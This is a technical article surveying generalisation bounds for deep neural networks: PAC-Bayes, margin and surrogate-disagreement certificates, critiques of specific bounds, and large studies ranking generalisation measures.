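Ω = [ L_D(w̄) − L_D(Q) ] − [ L_S(w̄) − L_S(Q) ].

Each bracket is a Jensen gap, the loss at the average weights minus the average loss. If the loss is convex in the weights, the first bracket is never positive and we can drop it. The remaining term is the amount by which noise raises the training loss, and it doesn't shrink as n grows. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the general method has to control the difference between the brackets.

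That difference can be much smaller than either bracket. In the earlier example, the curvatures sum to 10 and the noise has variance 0.01, so noise raises the training loss by five points. If the curvatures on new data sum to 9, noise raises the true loss by 4.5 points, and Ω is only half a point.

Nobody can compute Ω, because it contains the true loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound it for all centres within a distance R of the origin, for Gaussian noise of a fixed standard deviation σ. The penalty has two parts:

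2cRσ sqrt( (β²J + ℓ²H)/n ) + 8σ²B sqrt( 2 ln(8/δ)/n ).

ℓ and β limit the slope and curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. J and H measure, on the training data, how strongly and how nonlinearly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. σ²B is the largest Jensen gap on any example, and c is an absolute constant. Both parts vanish as n grows, but B is a worst case. If noise could change the average loss on a single example by 0.5, the second part alone would be 5.2 points at n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05.

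The method needs a smooth loss, and the error rate isn't smooth. A practitioner can instead bound a smooth loss that is never below the error rate. The resulting bound on the error rate is looser, but training can minimise the same loss that the bound uses.

### Margins

An older method works on the error rate directly. The margin of an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Suppose noise in the weights changes every score by less than γ/4, on every possible input. Then no margin changes by more than γ/2. If the trained network gets an example wrong, the noisy networks have a margin of at most γ/2 on it. If a noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the trained network has a margin of at most γ there. Together with a PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy networks, this gives

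true error of the trained network ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + a PAC-Bayes term.

Neyshabur and others used this argument for deep networks in 2018. Gaussian noise in the weights occasionally changes a score by more than γ/4, so they restrict the posterior to weights that keep every score within γ/4 of its original value. If those weights carry at least half of the posterior's probability, the restricted posterior's KL divergence from the prior is at most twice the original plus 1.4 nats.

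Requiring the condition to hold "on every possible input" makes the bound much looser. Take a linear score with 10,000 weights and inputs of length 1. Noise with standard deviation σ changes the score on a typical input by about σ, but on the worst input by about 100σ. The noise must therefore be 100 times smaller than it would need to be for typical inputs, which makes the distance term in the KL divergence 10,000 times larger. For deep networks, the analysis multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Ten layers that can each double the length of some input give a factor of 1,024, even if the network stretches no real image by close to that much.

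In 2020 Banerjee and others required only that large changes in the margin be rare. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that this leaves a residual term that depends on γ and doesn't shrink with more data.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's objection

Nagarajan and Kolter found that margin bounds of this type can grow with the size of the training set while the actual generalisation gap shrinks. They also argued that the problem is more fundamental than loose constants. A version of their linear example, with numbers chosen here, illustrates this.

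There are 100 training examples with labels of +1 or −1. One coordinate of each input equals the label. Another 10,000 coordinates are Gaussian noise, each with variance 0.02, so the noise in each input has a squared length of about 200. The learner's weights are the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, the label coordinate contributes 100 towards the right answer and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 20, so the classifier is wrong on about three in ten million new inputs.

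If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, the mirrored set is exactly as likely a sample as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But on each mirrored example, the noise the classifier memorised contributes about −200, which outweighs the 100, so the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong.

A PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed prior must hold on nearly all samples, including mirrored ones, and for every posterior at once. Take a posterior concentrated so tightly around the trained weights that it behaves like them. On the mirrored set its training error is 1 and its true error is ε, about 3 in 10 million. Since kl(1, ε) = ln(1/ε), the binary-KL bound can hold there only if

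KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ≥ n ln(1/ε),

which is about 1,500 nats. On the original set, where the training error is zero, the same 1,500 nats give a certificate of 1 − ε. A nearly perfect classifier therefore gets a nearly empty guarantee, whatever the prior.

The argument has gaps that later work exploited. The mirrored set makes the classifier look worse than it is, so the argument doesn't rule out a bound that only has to prevent the classifier from looking better than it is. The argument also doesn't rule out bounds whose prior is learned from some of the examples, because the mirrored set would produce a different prior. This is why a prior learned from the earliest training points could produce a useful bound in the earlier variant of this problem.

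Jeffrey Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy gave another reply in 2020, which was to bound the error of a surrogate, a simpler model coupled to the trained one, and then bound the difference between the two. In the example, the surrogate can be the trained classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It makes no mistakes on the original set or the mirrored one, and it differs from the trained classifier on only three in ten million new data points. With this approach the theory still applies, but in this example it requires knowing which coordinates are noise.

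### A certified surrogate and unlabelled data

*Bound to Disagree*, by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, measures that difference instead of deriving it. If two classifiers predict the same label, they are both right or both wrong. Their error rates can therefore differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree:

true error of the network ≤ true error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

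The first term comes from any bound that suits the surrogate. Estimating the second requires fresh inputs but no labels, and the exact binomial bound turns the number of disagreements into an upper limit on that term. The network can be of any kind and trained in any way, as long as training didn't use the fresh inputs.

Bazinet and colleagues certified a convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with about 10,800 and 9,000 unlabelled images respectively. They built the surrogates in five ways. The first trains on a random subset and tests on the rest. Two others train on a subset that an algorithm selects, so the bound includes a penalty for the selection. One of these, Pick-To-Learn, adds examples to its subset step by step. The last two start from a network trained on part of the data, then add either a compressed update or Gaussian noise. The table gives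 their bounds at 99% confidence.

| Surrogate | MNIST, error | CIFAR-10, error | MNIST, log loss | CIFAR-10, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% | 0.074 | 0.686 |
| Selected subset, best of three methods | 21.50% | 81.72% | 0.904 | 5.708 |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% | 1.267 | 7.494 |
| Compressed update | 3.45% | 35.06% | 0.176 | 1.785 |
| Gaussian posterior | 4.83% | 28.13% | 0.259 | 1.420 |
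| Test result of the network itself | 0.50% | 5.84% | 0.015 | 0.225 |

The log-loss bounds require labels on the fresh examples, and smoothing caps the loss at 9.21. For comparison, a bound based on the size of the weights exceeded 300 million percent on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10 the surrogates are the weak point. The surrogate with the compressed update had a test error of 14.95% and a certificate of 20.15%. Since the network's own error was 5.84%, the two must disagree on at least 9.1% of images. The method adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, so images that the network gets right and the surrogate gets wrong still count against the network. The sum is 24.1%, and more data could not bring the bound on the network's error below that. For the Gaussian surrogate, which had a test error of 11.33% and a certificate of 14.04%, the same calculation gives a minimum of 16.8%.

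The best results come from the random subset, whose guarantee is an ordinary test-set bound on labelled data. If the fresh images had labels, testing the network on them directly would certify an error of about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.4% on CIFAR-10. The method therefore makes sense when inputs are much easier to get than labels. It doesn't need many inputs, since on MNIST the bound varied a lot with fewer than 1,000 images and barely improved beyond one or two thousand.

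Bazinet and colleagues also trained surrogates to imitate two language models that classify Amazon reviews. They used the same unlabelled reviews for training and for the bound, so the surrogate's description length appears in the bound twice. They measured error with the Huber loss, which here is at most 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose test loss was 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, whose test loss was 0.010.

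The disagreement term is also useful by itself. For both language models, it guaranteed that the error rate of a copy stored at four bits per weight was within about two percentage points of the original's, although neither the copy nor the original had a non-vacuous bound on its own error rate.

### A bound with no surrogate

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, propose a bound that applies to the trained network and needs only its training data. They divide the input space into 200 regions and count the training examples in each. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on those counts, the sample size and the confidence level. For 30 networks trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images, with randomly placed regions, the bound ranges from 40.1% to 55.9% at 95% confidence, while the test errors range from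 11.8% to 30.1%.

The added term is 36.65 points for all 30 networks because it doesn't depend on the network. A term like that can't give a valid bound for a model trained on the data. For example, a lookup table could store all the training images with their labels and output "goldfish" for any other image. Its training error would be zero, so the formula would give an upper bound of 36.65% on its true error, but its true error would be about 99.9%, since goldfish is one class in a thousand.

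The proof seems to go wrong where it treats the trained model as fixed and then averages over the models that training might have produced. Once we know which model came out of training, the training examples are no longer independent draws from D. For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.1 points without using the regions. Bazinet and colleagues also object that an earlier version of the experiments built the regions from the training set, which the theorem's conditions rule out.

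### Certifying, ranking and explaining

Even a correct bound of this form would rank the 30 networks by training error alone. It would give the best certificate to the first version of the vision transformer ViT-L/16, which had a test error of 20.3%, and a worse one to a large RegNet model with a test error of 13.9%.

A bound can be valid and still rank models badly. Among Dziugaite and Roy's networks trained on true labels, the one with the tightest certificate, 16.1%, had a test error of 1.8%, while the one with the loosest, 22.3%, had a test error of 1.5%. Conversely, a quantity that always equals ten times the generalisation gap would rank models' gaps perfectly but be useless as a certificate for many of them.

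A third aim, explaining why training works, is harder to test. A held-out test set serves only the first two aims. At the other extreme, the VC dimension depends on so little that it wrongly predicts what happens when a network gets wider or deeper. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a satisfactory theory must lie between a test set and the VC dimension. It has to use some properties of the data or the training algorithm, and give up some precision to ignore irrelevant details.

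### Ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of ranking in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, varying the batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They trained each network until its log loss reached the same threshold, then computed about 40 measures for it, some taken from bounds and others from experiments.

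Kendall's τ scores a measure by comparing networks in pairs. A pair agrees if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap. τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a τ of 0.4 with no ties means 70% agree.

A high τ can be misleading. If deeper networks have smaller gaps, any quantity that tracks depth will score well, even if it is unrelated to generalisation. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single setting, and averaged the results over all groups and settings. A measure that tracked depth and was otherwise random would have an overall τ of 0.362, but only 0.11 on this stricter score.

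Measures based on sharpness, including those from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some tended to be larger when the gap was smaller. The product of the layers' stretching factors, which appears in the margin bounds above, had a very strong negative correlation with the gap. Some measures of the training process, such as the noise in the gradients, were also predictive.

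Sharpness could predict the generalisation gap without causing it, for example if changing the batch size affects both. Jiang and colleagues call their controls only a small step towards separating causation from correlation.

### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to the averaging and proposed scoring each measure by its worst experimental setting instead. A measure that orders every pair correctly in nine settings and every pair wrongly in the tenth has an average score of 90%, but it has failed as a theory of generalisation, and the average doesn't show where.

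"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (Dziugaite et al., 2020) trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes, and evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of these networks. Under at least one change of setting, every measure was wrong every time about whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink, so no measure had a better worst-case score than a coin flip.

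The results varied by setting. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, and measures based on weight size did best when the learning rate changed. None was reliable when width or depth changed, although some PAC-Bayes measures worked well in a large share of those settings. This fits the earlier study's finding that PAC-Bayes measures do well on average, but nobody can rely on them for comparisons in settings where they haven't been checked.

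Worst-case scoring is a demanding standard, and it depends on which settings the experimenter includes. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues accept that no useful theory will hold under every possible intervention. Their example is the support vector machine, for which a valid bound grows with the length of the weight vector. Multiplying the weights by ten after training leaves the predictions the same but makes the bound worse. The vector's length is a by-product of the training rule and the data, not a cause of good generalisation, so it is informative only if nobody changes it directly.

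### Changes that barely affect the error

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, looked for such interference in ordinary training. They trained a 50-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST and tracked the path norm, which adds up the products of weights along every route from input to output. With small training sets and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 under SGD with momentum and below 1 under Adam, another common optimiser. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million, and the test error hardly changed.

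They also proved that, for networks whose normalisation layers make the scale of the weights irrelevant, a suitable schedule of growing learning rates makes the weights larger without changing the predictions at any step. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights must then grow too.

The PAC-Bayes measure with a prior centred at the origin was steadier, but its values were nearly identical for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though test errors on them differed widely. It was stable partly because it was insensitive to the difficulty of the task.

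One PAC-Bayes bound did track difficulty. It concerns functions instead of weights, and uses the marginal likelihood, here the share p of randomly initialised networks that fit all the training labels. With a KL divergence of ln(1/p) and no training errors, the binary-KL bound becomes

−ln(1 − L_D(Q)) ≤ ( ln(1/p) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

For random yes-or-no labels, p averages 2^(−n) and the certificate is about 50%, as it should be. Easier labels have a larger p. Zhang and Louis tested the bound on two-class versions of the three data sets. It ranked the data sets correctly, rose smoothly as more labels were corrupted, and fell with the test error as the training set grew.

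It does so without using the trained network, so it can't distinguish one optimiser from another. Zhang and Louis also estimate p with an approximation for very wide networks that leaves out the features a real network learns. The bound suggests why some data sets are easier than others for a given architecture, but it doesn't help in choosing between two trained models.

They also doubt that compression bounds explain generalisation. When they recomputed the image-classification bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as the data set grew, while the KL term stayed almost flat. Most of the bound therefore came from the training error of a compressed network that fits its data much less well than the original. The bound is still valid, but it does little to explain how the original network could fit its data almost perfectly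 and still generalise.

### No measure is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved that for overparameterised models, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all data distributions. A better measure may therefore not fix all the failures in these studies.

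A simplified version of the argument compares two learners. There are a million equally likely inputs, and a fixed rule, chosen by one coin flip per input, labels each one yes or no. The first learner happens to output this rule whatever data it sees. The second memorises its 100 training examples and flips a coin to label each of the other inputs.

Both learners output a model that looks like a million random coin flips and fits the training labels perfectly, so the pair of training set and model has exactly the same distribution for both. But the first learner's true error is zero, and the second's is about 50%. If a bound depends only on the training set and the model, and is valid for the second learner on 95% of training sets, it must be about 50% or more on those sets. It must then also be that high for the first learner at least 95% of the time. This applies to bounds based on margins,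 weight norms or sharpness, and to PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. A prior concentrated on the true rule would give the first learner a tight bound, but only for that rule.

A bound that also depends on the learning algorithm could distinguish these two learners. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns well on certain distributions, no such bound can be tight for it on all distributions. On the other side of this trade-off, an algorithm that ignores its data learns nothing, but its training error is a good estimate of its true error.

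A tight bound must therefore use some information about the data distribution, such as a prior that suits the task. Held-out examples provide this information directly, so the theorem doesn't apply to a test set.
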